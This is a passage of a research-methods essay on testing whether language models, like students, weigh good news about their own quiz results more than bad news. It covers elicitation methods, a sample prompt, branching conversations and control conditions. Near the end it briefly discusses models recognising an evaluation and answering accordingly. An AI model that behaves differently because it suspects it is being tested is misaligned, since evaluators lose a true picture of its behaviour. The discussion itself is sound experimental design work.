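So students earn the most on average by answering honestly, but an answer that is 20 points off costs them only about 6 cents on average. The researchers made the rule easier to follow by describing the lottery as a robot with an unknown chance of scoring in the top half. Students stated how good the robot would have to be before they preferred to bet on it. The researchers also told them that naming their true probability would maximise their chance of winning.

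Unlike the quadratic scoring rule, the lottery method works for anyone who prefers a higher chance of $3 to a lower one, however cautious they are about risk. The quadratic rule can also reward a student who expects to do badly for doing badly on purpose. Under the lottery method, a better score never lowers the student's chance of winning the $3.

The main objection is that people like betting on themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, tested this with 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich. The students reproduced strings of digits shown on a screen, then estimated their chance of being in the top half on a logic quiz they were about to take. For one group, the alternative to betting on the quiz was a lottery, as in the usual method, while for the other it was a bet on how they had done in the digit task, with the odds adjusted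 to match the lottery. The second group was betting on themselves either way, so enjoying such bets gave them no reason to exaggerate their chances on the quiz.

The average estimate was 64.2% with the lottery and 54.5% with the digit task, whereas a well-calibrated group would average 50%. The researchers conclude that the lottery method inflated reports by about 18%, and that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence was exaggeration. In a second experiment, they found that people dislike betting on their own poor performance.

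Exaggeration of this kind can look like asymmetric updating. Suppose a student privately believes 50% and responds equally to good and bad news, with a responsiveness of 0.35. If they inflate every report by 18%, they state 59% at first, 70% after good news and 48% after bad. The estimated β_H is then 0.45 and the estimated β_L is 0.41, a gap about half the size of the one in the original experiment. The effect is smaller for people with lower beliefs. Exaggeration can't explain why the students who received two good and two bad signals ended up more confident, because someone whose belief returns to its starting point would inflate it by the same amount as before.

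### What a payment means to a model

The lottery method assumes that the person wants the $3. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that such an assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that it is hard to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation.

A payment that is only described can still change what a model writes. Todasco asked three models to predict whether other models would answer questions correctly. In half the runs, the predicting models also bet an imaginary currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction. Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.089). But predictions with large bets were right more often than those with small ones, 99% of the time for bets of 40,000 coins or more and 74% for bets of up to 1,000.

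This is reasonable evidence that models can express confidence through bets, but not that the coins made them more honest. The runs without bets asked only for yes or no, so they don't show whether a plain request for a percentage would have worked as well. The models were also betting on others, so the study doesn't show whether models prefer to bet on themselves, as the students did. One model staked a single coin on every question for one round and then began betting freely, so stake size depends on betting style as well as belief.

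### Four measures of the prior

The simplest measure is a stated percentage. It takes one request and works with any model, including those that return only text. But the answer can depend heavily on the format. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The formats barely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the choice format, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so a model that was more than two thirds sure should have answered. Yet when the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 27% of the time. These were small models from an old family, and stronger ones are more consistent.

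Token probabilities give a finer reading. A model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The experimenter can ask whether the claim is true and read off the probability of "yes", or look at the digits of a stated probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the first digit after "0." and takes the average

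c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05), for d from 0 to 9,

where P(d) is the probability of digit d. If the model gives 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, then c is 0.76. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses both the tens and the units digits for the same purpose, because stated confidences bunch on a few values.

An average of this kind reduces the rounding problem, but the one-digit version can't go below 5% or above 95%, so it understates movement near 0% and 100%. Computing the average also requires access to the probabilities, which not every developer gives. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can make its token probabilities less accurate. If the model reasons before answering, the probability of "yes" may mostly reflect the conclusion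 it has already written down.

A third measure is the share of "yes" answers when the experimenter asks the same question many times. This share can differ from the probability the model assigns, because a model that thinks it has a 70% chance of being in the top half might sensibly answer "yes" 100% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise. With a true share of 60%, a hundred samples leave a standard error of about 0.2 in log odds, nearly three times the gap between good and bad news in the original experiment. Repetition works better on the quiz questions themselves. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and found that agreement among them separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did. This agreement gives the experimenter an independent estimate of how well the model did, but it doesn't measure the model's belief about its rank.

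The fourth measure is a choice that depends on the belief. In the Delegate Game, described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, the model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then answers each question or hands it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. If it hands over the questions it would have got wrong, the team's accuracy rises above what the model achieved alone.

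Eight of 11 models managed this on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual ones. The correlation between a model's decision to answer and its correctness on the plain test never exceeded 0.32. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also delegated too much overall, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was much the same in a version without a teammate, where the model could only answer or pass.

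One decision to delegate shows only that the model puts its own chances below the teammate's. To measure the model's belief as a number, the experimenter can adapt the students' lottery. The model chooses between receiving a point if its score is in the top half and receiving a point with probability x, and the experimenter repeats the question in separate conversations with different values of x. The value at which the model switches is the probability it assigns to being in the top half. A constant preference for one option cancels out of the measured change in belief if it shifts the switching point by the same amount in log odds before and after the signal.

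Questions about betting odds are best avoided. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4o for fair odds on its own answers. With a short prompt, it gave 1:1 odds in 81% of cases, although about two thirds of its answers were right.

Researchers disagree about which measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that some studies favour stated confidence, others token probabilities and others agreement between samples. It also shows that the ranking of these measures can change depending on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split over whether models can usefully assess themselves at all. For a strong model, a stated percentage is probably the best main measure, with the lottery choice on a subset of quizzes as a check.

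### Whether stated beliefs predict behaviour

Smolin and Wilder give the best reason to trust a stated percentage. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. They asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about probability, and the other 13 called for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient, whether to do so if the probability was at least 20%, or whether to accept a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not.

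The researchers then found that, for the most capable models, a single hidden number per case could account for all 16 answers. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief. When they inferred it from some answers and used it to predict the rest, it ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, but in weak models it had much less.

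Wording also affected weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet than when it gave an equivalent threshold. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest model. A belief inferred from a weak model's bet may therefore differ from its stated belief even if nothing else has changed.

Yamin and colleagues applied a stricter test to medical diagnosis. If a stated probability captures all the model's information about a patient, adding the model's decision to that probability shouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The decisions did improve predictions, though only slightly for the strongest models.

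These beliefs were all about patients, players and experiments rather than the model's own score, and a model's beliefs about itself may be less coherent. But an experimenter can easily run Yamin and colleagues' test on the claim about rank, using the stated prior, the choice between the bet and the lottery, and the true result.

### Questions about ability and effort

Models can be asked about more than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities. In most settings, ratings of effort and ability predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on recall tasks. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals were almost useless.

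A rating of 7 out of 10 for ability isn't a probability, so Bayes' rule can't be used to calculate how far it should move after a signal. The experimenter could convert it to a probability by checking how often models with that rating succeed, but the result would be the experimenter's estimate, not the model's belief. The ratings are more useful as a check on the probabilities the model states. If its stated probability rises from 50% to 75% after good news while its ability rating stays the same, the model may just be applying a formula to the number. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked about confidence last to keep the questions from influencing each other.

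### How the measurement fails

Rounding is easy to spot because a few values account for most of the answers. It distorts the results most when the model's priors are mostly on one side of 50%. Asking for a decimal place may only turn 75% into 75.0%, so it is better to use token probabilities or average the answers over many conversations.

Answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log odds, and leaving them out could discard most of the data from a model that often answers 100%. If the experimenter replaces 100% with a slightly lower number, the result can depend heavily on which number they choose. Suppose a model moves from 95% to 100% after good news. Its responsiveness is 1.5 if the 100% is recorded as 99%, and 5.7 if it is recorded as 99.99%.

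Jhang tried asking for five estimates, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. This reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But it also changed how far the models moved in response to new information, from 13.7 points less to 0.5 points more. A model could therefore look conservative merely because of the question format, so the prior and the posterior need the same format, as do all the models being compared.

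Refusals and unreadable answers matter most when they are more common after one kind of news. If a model declines to give a number mainly after bad news, the bad-news answers that remain aren't typical. Missing answers can also be common. With Llama 3.1 70B, Smolin and Wilder got usable answers to all 16 questions in only 63% of the Werewolf cases. Jhang's rules are a good example to follow. Jhang repeated a failed request once, recorded the answer as missing if it failed again, and checked whether the conclusion would hold if every missing answer had been the least favourable one possible. Experimenters should also report the number of refusals separately for good and bad news.

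A stock modest answer is harder to detect than a refusal because it includes a number. A model might write that, as an AI, it can't know how it compares with others, and then say 50%. If it gives the same figure for an easy quiz and an impossible one, or for "top half" and "top tenth", the figure doesn't reflect a belief about its score. Another check is to ask some copies how likely they are to be in the bottom half, since the top-half and bottom-half probabilities should add up to about 100%.

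Finally, a model that has already stated a prior, such as "60%", may stay close to it or use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior from it, as in a textbook exercise. Jhang avoided this by asking for the prior and the posterior in separate conversations, and Yamin and colleagues did the same with beliefs and decisions. But when the claim is about the model's answers on the current quiz, both conversations have to start from the same quiz transcript. Stated beliefs also vary between attempts, so the prior should be an average over several attempts.

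The experimenter can also measure the anchoring directly by changing the stated prior from 60% to 70% in a copy of the conversation, leaving the rest unchanged, and giving the same signal. If the posterior rises too, the model is relying at least partly on the number in the text.

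## Writing the signals and the prompts

After measuring the prior, the experimenter gives the model good or bad news. The two versions should differ only in direction, since a longer or harsher sentence for bad news could itself produce a gap between β_H and β_L. Matching them is fairly easy with a language model because the experimenter controls every word, but it is much harder to tell whether the model has revised a belief or merely solved a probability exercise.

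### A sample prompt

The original experiment used two robots, Wise Bob and Joke Bob, to give a concrete reason why a message is right 75% of the time, and they work just as well in a prompt. The text below is an illustration that doesn't come from a published study, and it continues a conversation in which the model has just taken a quiz.

> You have just answered 20 questions. Nineteen other AI models answered the same questions. We ranked all 20 models by the number of correct answers and broke ties at random, so ten models are in the top half and ten are in the bottom half. One of two robots will send you a message about your result. Wise Bob always tells the truth. Joke Bob ignores your result and says "top half" or "bottom half" with equal probability. A computer chose the robot at random, with a 50% chance of each, and you won't find out which one it chose. The message is therefore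 right 75% of the time, whichever half you are in. The message is: "Your score is in the top half." What is the probability that your score is in the top half? Reply with a number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.

For bad news, the experimenter changes "top" to "bottom" in the message. To measure the prior, they leave out the line with the message. In half the runs, they should describe Joke Bob first, mention the bottom half before the top half, and ask for the probability of being in the bottom half. Otherwise, a model that is merely biased toward the words "top half" would look optimistic.

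The question needs the same wording before and after the signal. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models the chance that a coin would land heads and then showed them more tosses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, revised its answer after the new tosses when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, but not when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100, although the two questions are equivalent under Bayes' rule.

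Researchers can also ask the model which robot sent the message. If the model's prior of being in the top half is 50%, the two robots should remain equally likely after either message. If the prior is 60%, Wise Bob should have a 55% chance of being the sender after good news and a 44% chance after bad news, which leaves 56% for Joke Bob. A model that gives Joke Bob a higher chance than that after bad news is explaining the news away, even if its stated probability of being in the top half looks correct.

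### Belief or arithmetic

A model may well recognise the sample prompt as a textbook problem, and it can then get the exact answer by applying Bayes' rule to its prior. Its β_H and β_L would both be 1, even if it reacted quite differently to praise and criticism in an ordinary conversation, so finding no asymmetry would show only that the model can do the calculation.

Models have been able to do such calculations for some time. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) gave four OpenAI models problems from older experiments on people. In a typical problem, somebody rolls a die to choose between two cages, then draws six balls from the chosen cage, putting each one back before drawing the next. The participant has to work out which cage was used. The researchers divided each participant's chance of choosing correctly by the best possible chance, and called this ratio efficiency.

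People were more than 96% efficient. GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people in one experiment and 21.9% less efficient in a harder one that asked for a probability. GPT-4 roughly matched people, GPT-4o beat them by 1% and 3.5%, and o1 came close to 100% in a smaller test. The models' written reasoning showed that GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, while GPT-4 usually identified the need for Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra.

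Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found similar progress in 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They used ten questions about beliefs that psychologists had designed to expose human errors. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, larger models answered more like people and less rationally. A model that does well on probability problems could therefore still favour good news, if doing so depends on what it prefers to believe.

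Models that don't write out their reasoning do worse. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families (Falcon 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia). The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and had not been trained as assistants. A model might read that somebody preferred "social observers", which should make Jane Austen more likely than Shakespeare to be that person's favourite author. The researchers compared the change in the model's log odds between the two authors with the change implied by the probabilities the model gave that evidence under each author.

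Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but all of them updated too little, with slopes between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten models listed. The students' responsiveness was similar, but that may be a coincidence, because the benchmark here was the model's own view of the evidence, not a stated accuracy. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models often start with a wrong idea of how a coin will land but then revise it roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

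Li and colleagues tested newer and larger models, and their results show how much written reasoning matters. They showed a model 64 coin tosses, either one by one or as a total, then added 16 more and measured how far its estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the model treated the old ones as equal to, which should be 64. Without written reasoning, nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) gave the old tosses a weight of 20 to 53 when shown them one by one and 9 to 151 when shown the total. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

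When three of these models reasoned first, the figure was between 58 and 67 in either format. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were also close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol weighted the summary only 55% to 73% as much as the list.

A model that does well on textbook problems may still update badly elsewhere. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B what cards its opponent held in two-player poker. Over 1,084 answers, its revisions were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the strength of the evidence was only about 0.06. This is one fairly old model, and newer ones may do better.

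We expect a strong model that reasons before it answers to show responsiveness close to 1 for both kinds of news, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model treats good and bad news alike. An asymmetry would be more informative, because the model would have had to disregard the arithmetic. Its written reasoning may show when that happens. For example, a model might multiply the odds by three after good news, but after bad news write that Joke Bob probably sent the message and keep its old estimate. The experimenter should therefore count how often the model calculates after each kind of news.

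### Turning off the written reasoning

The simplest remedy is to ask only for a number, as the sample prompt does, and to turn off any separate reasoning step. The model then has less opportunity to work through the formula, and the benchmark is still exact.

This isn't always possible. Li and colleagues couldn't turn off the reasoning step in Claude Opus 5.5, and researchers can't tell from a commercial model's reply whether it calculated first. Open models may also calculate without writing anything down. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B's estimates closely followed the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses, although it counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time.

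Models that answer immediately are also more sensitive to format. Li and colleagues took lists and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of six models, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. In the original experiment, good news moved students only about 1.23 times as far as bad news. If an experimenter wrote good news as a sentence and bad news as a score, the difference in format could easily hide an effect of that size or create a false one.

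The result may depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Many people use models that do, and a bias that disappears with reasoning may never affect these users. It makes sense to run the test both with and without reasoning.

### Showing the accuracy through examples

The experimenter can show the model a list of past messages about other test takers, along with their true results, instead of stating that messages are right 75% of the time. For example, the list might show that 15 of 20 test takers in the top half and 15 of 20 in the bottom half received the right message. The model then isn't given an accuracy figure to put into the formula.

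Gupta and colleagues give some support for this approach. They found that examples of coin tosses influenced models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. But the study by Li and colleagues suggests that this depends on how the experimenter measures the model's belief. In small models, a list of tosses strongly affected which outcome the model predicted next but had little effect on the estimate it gave when asked. Stated figures mostly showed the opposite pattern. The larger models' estimates followed the lists much more closely. An experimenter who asks a small model for percentages may therefore find that the examples barely change its answers.

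Examples also change the benchmark, because a short list leaves the accuracy uncertain. If a model starts with no view about the accuracy and sees k correct messages out of n, its best estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Six correct out of eight gives 70%, so a signal should move the log odds by 0.85 rather than the 1.10 implied by 75% accuracy. Thirty correct out of 40 gives 74% and a step of 1.04. A perfect reasoner who had seen only eight examples would therefore look conservative against the usual benchmark of 1.10. The asymmetry is less affected, because β_H and β_L shrink together as long as the list contains the same number of errors in each direction.

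### Using words instead of numbers

A third option is to give feedback without numbers, such as "a marker who read two of your answers was impressed" or "was disappointed". This is closest to the feedback models receive in use. In Jhang's study of everyday scenes, a single sentence moved models' probabilities in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average, in all 15 set-ups, but nobody had established how far they should have moved.

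An asymmetry is hard to interpret unless the good and bad signals are known to be equally strong. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, signs of a patient's decline moved models' estimates more than matched signs of improvement did. The difference was 4.8 percentage points when the evidence was subtle, 12.1 when it was moderate and 19.7 when it was strong, and it remained after the researchers allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. The models may have overreacted to bad news, or the descriptions of decline may just have been stronger evidence.

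The experimenter therefore has to rate the strength of each comment separately. Asking a model for the strength directly seems to work badly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, found that a model asked for the log of the likelihood ratio (how much likelier the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't) gave inflated figures, often with the wrong sign. A better method was to have it score from 0 to 10 how well the evidence fitted each outcome, and then calculate

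λ = ln[(score if yes + 0.5) / (score if no + 0.5)].

Suppose a favourable comment scores 8 for a test taker in the top half and 3 for one in the bottom half, which gives a λ of 0.89. An unfavourable comment that scores 3 for the top half and 8 for the bottom half has a λ of −0.89, so the two comments are equally strong. If the unfavourable comment scored 2 instead of 3, its λ would be −1.22, which is 38% stronger. A one-point change in a single rating therefore has a larger effect than the asymmetry found in students, so the experimenter needs many comments and several ratings of each.

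The forecasting system also multiplied its total by 0.35 before revising a probability. Such scores are therefore better for checking that good and bad comments are equally strong than for deciding whether a model updates too little. The ratings should concern an unnamed test taker and come from separate conversations. If the model being tested supplies them, it might rate unfavourable comments as stronger and also update more on them, so the analysis would show no asymmetry. Ratings from people or other models would help reveal such an asymmetry.

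There is no standard set of comments to borrow. People who agree about a performance may describe it in very different words, and *Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026) notes that experimental economists have paid little attention to comments as feedback, although they are widely used. The numerical signal with reasoning turned off is probably the best main test, because its benchmark is exact. Comments can then show whether the result carries over to more natural feedback.

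### Continuing one conversation twice

A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it receives, so an experimenter can continue one saved conversation in several ways without any version affecting the others. Li and colleagues used this method to test how models with the same current estimate responded to the same new evidence.

For this experiment, the best place to save the conversation is after the quiz and the explanation of the robots, but before any question about probability. The experimenter then makes several copies. One gets only the question, which measures the prior. Another gets good news before the question, and another gets bad news before it. The model never sees its own stated prior, so it can't anchor on it.

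Another copy can get an irrelevant message of about the same length. Li and colleagues used a short description of a town library as a neutral passage in one experiment. If the model's estimate also changes after this message, some of its apparent response to news is just a response to extra text.

Each copy needs many repetitions. The experimenter should first average the log odds within each saved conversation and then compare the averages across quizzes, because repeating one quiz gives no information about the others.

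This design also removes the distortion that Barron described, in which a difference between strong and weak performers looks like an asymmetry. With branching, the same model with the same answers receives both kinds of news, so its ability can't explain a difference in how it responds to them.

### Real and invented signals

The drawback of branching is that one of the two messages must be false. If each case gets good and bad news equally often, the messages are right 50% of the time, not the 75% stated in the prompt. The model can't discover this within one conversation, but the prompt is still untrue. Experimental economists usually avoid deceiving participants, partly because people who expect tricks stop believing the instructions. Models might also learn to disbelieve instructions if transcripts of such experiments ended up in their training data.

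The experimenter can avoid the deception by drawing a new robot and message each time they continue a saved conversation, which makes the stated accuracy true. Out of 20 continuations, about 15 will carry the correct message and five the wrong one. The chance that all 20 carry the same message is only 0.3%, so nearly every saved conversation will receive both kinds of news, though the average for the rarer kind will be less precise.

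True statements only help if the model believes them. Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that the experimenter ignores the robots and always sends good news to be encouraging. A model in the top half would then have an 80% chance of getting good news, and one in the bottom half a 40% chance, so good news only doubles the odds of being in the top half. Bad news still divides those odds by three, because an experimenter who always sends good news would never send it. The model's β_H would be 0.63 and its β_L would be 1. It would look strongly pessimistic, even though it followed Bayes' rule and had no preference for either result.

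*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Suppose someone only partly trusts the stated process and suspects that a different one is producing the signals. If signals for one outcome arrive more often than the suspected process would produce them, the person's average belief moves towards that outcome. An experimenter can look for such suspicions by asking some copies of the model how often they would expect good news if they were in the bottom half. Under the stated process, the answer should be 25%.

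A second check is to change the stated accuracy. Under Bayes' rule, a signal should move the log odds by 0.41 if it is right 60% of the time, by 1.10 at 75% and by 2.20 at 90%. If the model's log odds move by the same amount each time, as Llama-3.1-70B's nearly did in poker, the model isn't using the accuracy. Li and colleagues also gave six models a report from a source with a stated record of being right 95% or 55% of the time, and only Qwen3-32B both discounted the report at first and dropped it when new evidence contradicted it.

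### Bad news that looks neutral

The way bad news looks can affect whether people accept it. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2020) gave people at the University of Warwick an IQ test and then three signals about whether they had scored in the top half. For one group, good news was a green ball with a plus sign and the words "You are in the top half", and bad news was a red ball with a minus sign and a similar message. For another group, bad news was a grey ball labelled only "...". The instructions explained what each colour implied, and participants had to answer questions about this before continuing.

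With red balls, people responded about equally to good news (β_H) and bad news (β_L), with both coefficients around 0.6. With grey balls, β_H was 0.482 and β_L was 0.244 (p = 0.028). To check whether grey balls were just confusing, the researchers also tested people with signals about a random number instead of their IQ. In that group the coefficients were 0.758 and 0.938, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.325), so people could evidently interpret a grey ball when it wasn't about their intelligence.

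The comparison between red and grey balls is imperfect because the grey balls were also weaker evidence. A red ball divided the odds by three and a grey one by two. The coefficients account for this, but people may treat weak evidence differently from strong evidence. Another part of the experiment gives better evidence that the wording itself matters. People chose between two equally informative kinds of feedback that differed only in whether good or bad news was grey. When the signals were about IQ, 74% chose grey bad news, compared with 47% when they were about a random number.

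Wording is easy to separate from strength in a prompt. The experimenter can keep every signal at 75% accuracy and run four versions: both messages in plain words, both as neutral codes such as "K" and "M", only the bad news in code, and only the good news in code. Swapping the codes in half the runs cancels out any associations the letters have. If a model discounts coded bad news about itself but not coded good news, it resembles the people at Warwick. If it discounts whichever message is in code, it probably finds codes harder to use.

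The description of the quiz may also matter. *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, an experiment on people, varied how relevant a task seemed to participants' self-image. It reports that people gave substantially more weight to good news than to bad because they enjoyed thinking well of themselves, and that those who received more bad news also played down the task's importance. With a model, an experimenter can describe the same questions as a test of general intelligence in some runs and as a trial of new quiz software in others.

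### The source and order of the news

Prompts should present good and bad news as coming from the same source. Jhang introduced identical information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reduced updating in 13 of 15 set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points, and in several set-ups it led to more revisions in the wrong direction. If only the bad news sounded second-hand, a model could look optimistic just because of the wording.

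A scoring program is a better source of news than the user, because bad news from a user can look like disagreement, and models often overreact to disagreement. Some command-line tools add hidden instructions, so it is best to send the prompts directly to the model. The prompts should also leave out any advice to be rational. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think like a rational investor made their answers slightly more rational, which could hide the bias the experiment is meant to measure.

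When there are several signals, their order becomes a problem, as it was for Coutts's participants. The experimenter can copy one saved conversation and give good news then bad in some copies, and bad news then good in others. The final estimates should be the same on average for both orders. If the last signal always counts for more, the model favours recent news, which is a different fault from favouring good news.

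The layout has to stay the same as well. Li and colleagues found that three models' estimates barely changed after 16 new coin tosses when these continued the line of earlier ones, but did change when the new tosses appeared on a new line. Stating the new tosses as a total moved several models' estimates about twice as far as listing them. Each signal should therefore appear separately and in the same format, not in a summary such as "two good messages and one bad".

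### When the model recognises the experiment

The names Wise Bob and Joke Bob appear in a well-known paper that may be in a model's training data. The model may also have learned the finding that people favour good news, and its answers could then imitate that bias or avoid it. The names in the sample prompt are therefore fine for an illustration but a poor choice for the main experiment.

New names and numbers make the model less likely to recognise the paper. If the computer chooses the truthful robot 60% of the time instead of 50%, messages are right 80% of the time, and each should move the log odds by 1.39. The experimenter can also run the original version from the same saved conversations. If β_H/β_L is much the same with the old and new names at the same accuracy, recognising the paper probably doesn't drive the result.

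A model may also realise that someone is studying its reactions. Imran and colleagues point out that the better a model is at drawing inferences from context, the harder it is to evaluate without the model taking the evaluation into account. The students also knew they were in an experiment, so this awareness doesn't by itself spoil the comparison. It matters more if the model guesses that the experiment is about bias and answers accordingly. The experimenter can ask the model what it thinks the purpose was and check whether the results differ by answer. This question must come last, after the experimenter has recorded the posterior, because asking it earlier could reveal the purpose.

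A more realistic setting would make it harder for the model to guess the experiment's purpose. For example, the model could write some code, receive a result from an automatic checker that is wrong a quarter of the time, and then estimate the chance that the code works. But a wrong estimate would then have consequences for users. If they would rather check working code than rely on broken code, the model has a good reason to state a low probability after bad news, and the experimenter could mistake this caution for pessimism.

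## Building control conditions

Suppose a model's responsiveness turns out to be 0.90 to good news about its quiz and 0.80 to bad news. That gap means little until the experimenter has run the same numbers on something else, such as a stranger's quiz, and subtracted one gap from the other:

D = (β_H − β_L for the model's own result) − (β_H − β_L in the control)

If the gap for the stranger's quiz is also 0.10, D is zero. If it is −0.05, because the model generally gives unfavourable evidence more weight, D is 0.15, and the first gap understated how differently the model treats news about itself.

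Models update unevenly even when no self is involved, as they did with patients' decline and improvement in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. The main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator. After the researchers adjusted for how far each estimate could still rise or fall, the gap between responses to decline and improvement slightly reversed for subtle evidence, but not for moderate or strong evidence. Neutral evidence didn't change the estimates, so the model wasn't just reacting to a longer prompt.

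In that study, bad news for the patient always meant a higher number, so the model may give more weight to bad news or to anything that raises its estimate. On a quiz where good news raises the estimate, the model would look pessimistic if it had a bias towards bad news and optimistic if it had a bias towards higher numbers. One control can't separate all such possibilities, so the experiment needs several.

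### The robot condition

Mobius and colleagues invited 120 of their students back after a month, and 78 completed the second experiment. Each student estimated the chance that a robot was in the top half. The researchers told the student the robot's starting probability, which was the student's own estimate after the quiz, rounded to the nearest 5%. A student who had said 63%, for example, got a robot with a 65% chance. If the robot was in the same half as the student, it received the same sequence of signals as the student had. The analysis covers only students who saw the same sequence both times.

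| Students included | Observations | Own result (β_H, β_L) | Own gap | Robot (β_H, β_L) | Robot gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated at least once, never the wrong way | 160 | 0.426, 0.330 | 0.096 | 0.788, 0.686 | 0.102 |
| The same, plus those who never updated | 248 | 0.349, 0.241 | 0.108 | 0.576, 0.477 | 0.099 |
| Everyone | 480 | 0.252, 0.161 | 0.091 | 0.310, 0.155 | 0.155 |

In the first row, the main specification, students responded about twice as strongly to news about the robot as to news about themselves. The asymmetry barely changed (D = −0.006). The researchers nevertheless describe the students as less asymmetric about the robot, because the ratio of β_H to β_L fell from 1.29 to 1.15.

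Whether the gap or the ratio is the better measure depends on what causes the asymmetry. If students trusted all signals about themselves half as much, both coefficients would halve, and so would the gap, but the ratio would stay the same. If they instead added a small fixed amount to every new estimate, the gap would stay the same however responsive they were. The first row fits the second explanation well, and implies that students shifted their estimates for both themselves and the robot upward by 0.05 to 0.06 in log odds, or a little over 1 percentage point near 50%.

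When the analysis includes everyone, the ratio is 1.57 for the students' own results and 2.00 for the robot's, so it no longer supports the researchers' interpretation either. The extra responsiveness to news about the robot also nearly disappears.

These estimates are imprecise. With four rounds in each experiment, 160 observations come from about 20 people. Neither gap in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.302 for the students' own results and 0.454 for the robot's). If the errors in the two robot coefficients are independent, the standard error of D is about 0.2, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4. Under the same assumption, an experiment would need roughly 1,300 people to have a good chance of detecting a D of 0.07.

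The working paper's robot condition therefore provides some evidence that people update less when the news is about themselves, but almost none on whether this personal relevance causes the asymmetry between good and bad news. According to its abstract, the journal version includes a series of experiments, so its claim that both biases are much weaker in the control may rest on data from more than these 20 people.

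A larger version would still have had problems. Students had to form their own prior about themselves but received a stated one for the robot, and everyone did the robot task second. They may also have wanted the robot to do well. If the payment rule was the same as before, a student who reported 60% would have a 92% chance of winning the $3 with a top-half robot and a 32% chance with a bottom-half one. Coutts found that an $80 prize made no difference to updating, so this last problem is probably minor.

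### The same test, described differently

Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, avoided most of these problems by keeping the test the same and changing how much it seemed to matter. At the Technical University of Munich, 419 people did 15 puzzles like those in an IQ test, then estimated their chance of being in the top half of their session. They then read one of two articles, which presented evidence either that IQ scores strongly predict things like income and health or that IQ tests are a poor measure of intelligence.

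Everyone then received two signals about their result. Each was delivered by a messenger chosen at random from three, two of whom always told the truth and one of whom always lied. Each signal therefore had a two-thirds chance of being right. Participants also knew they wouldn't learn their true result during the experiment.

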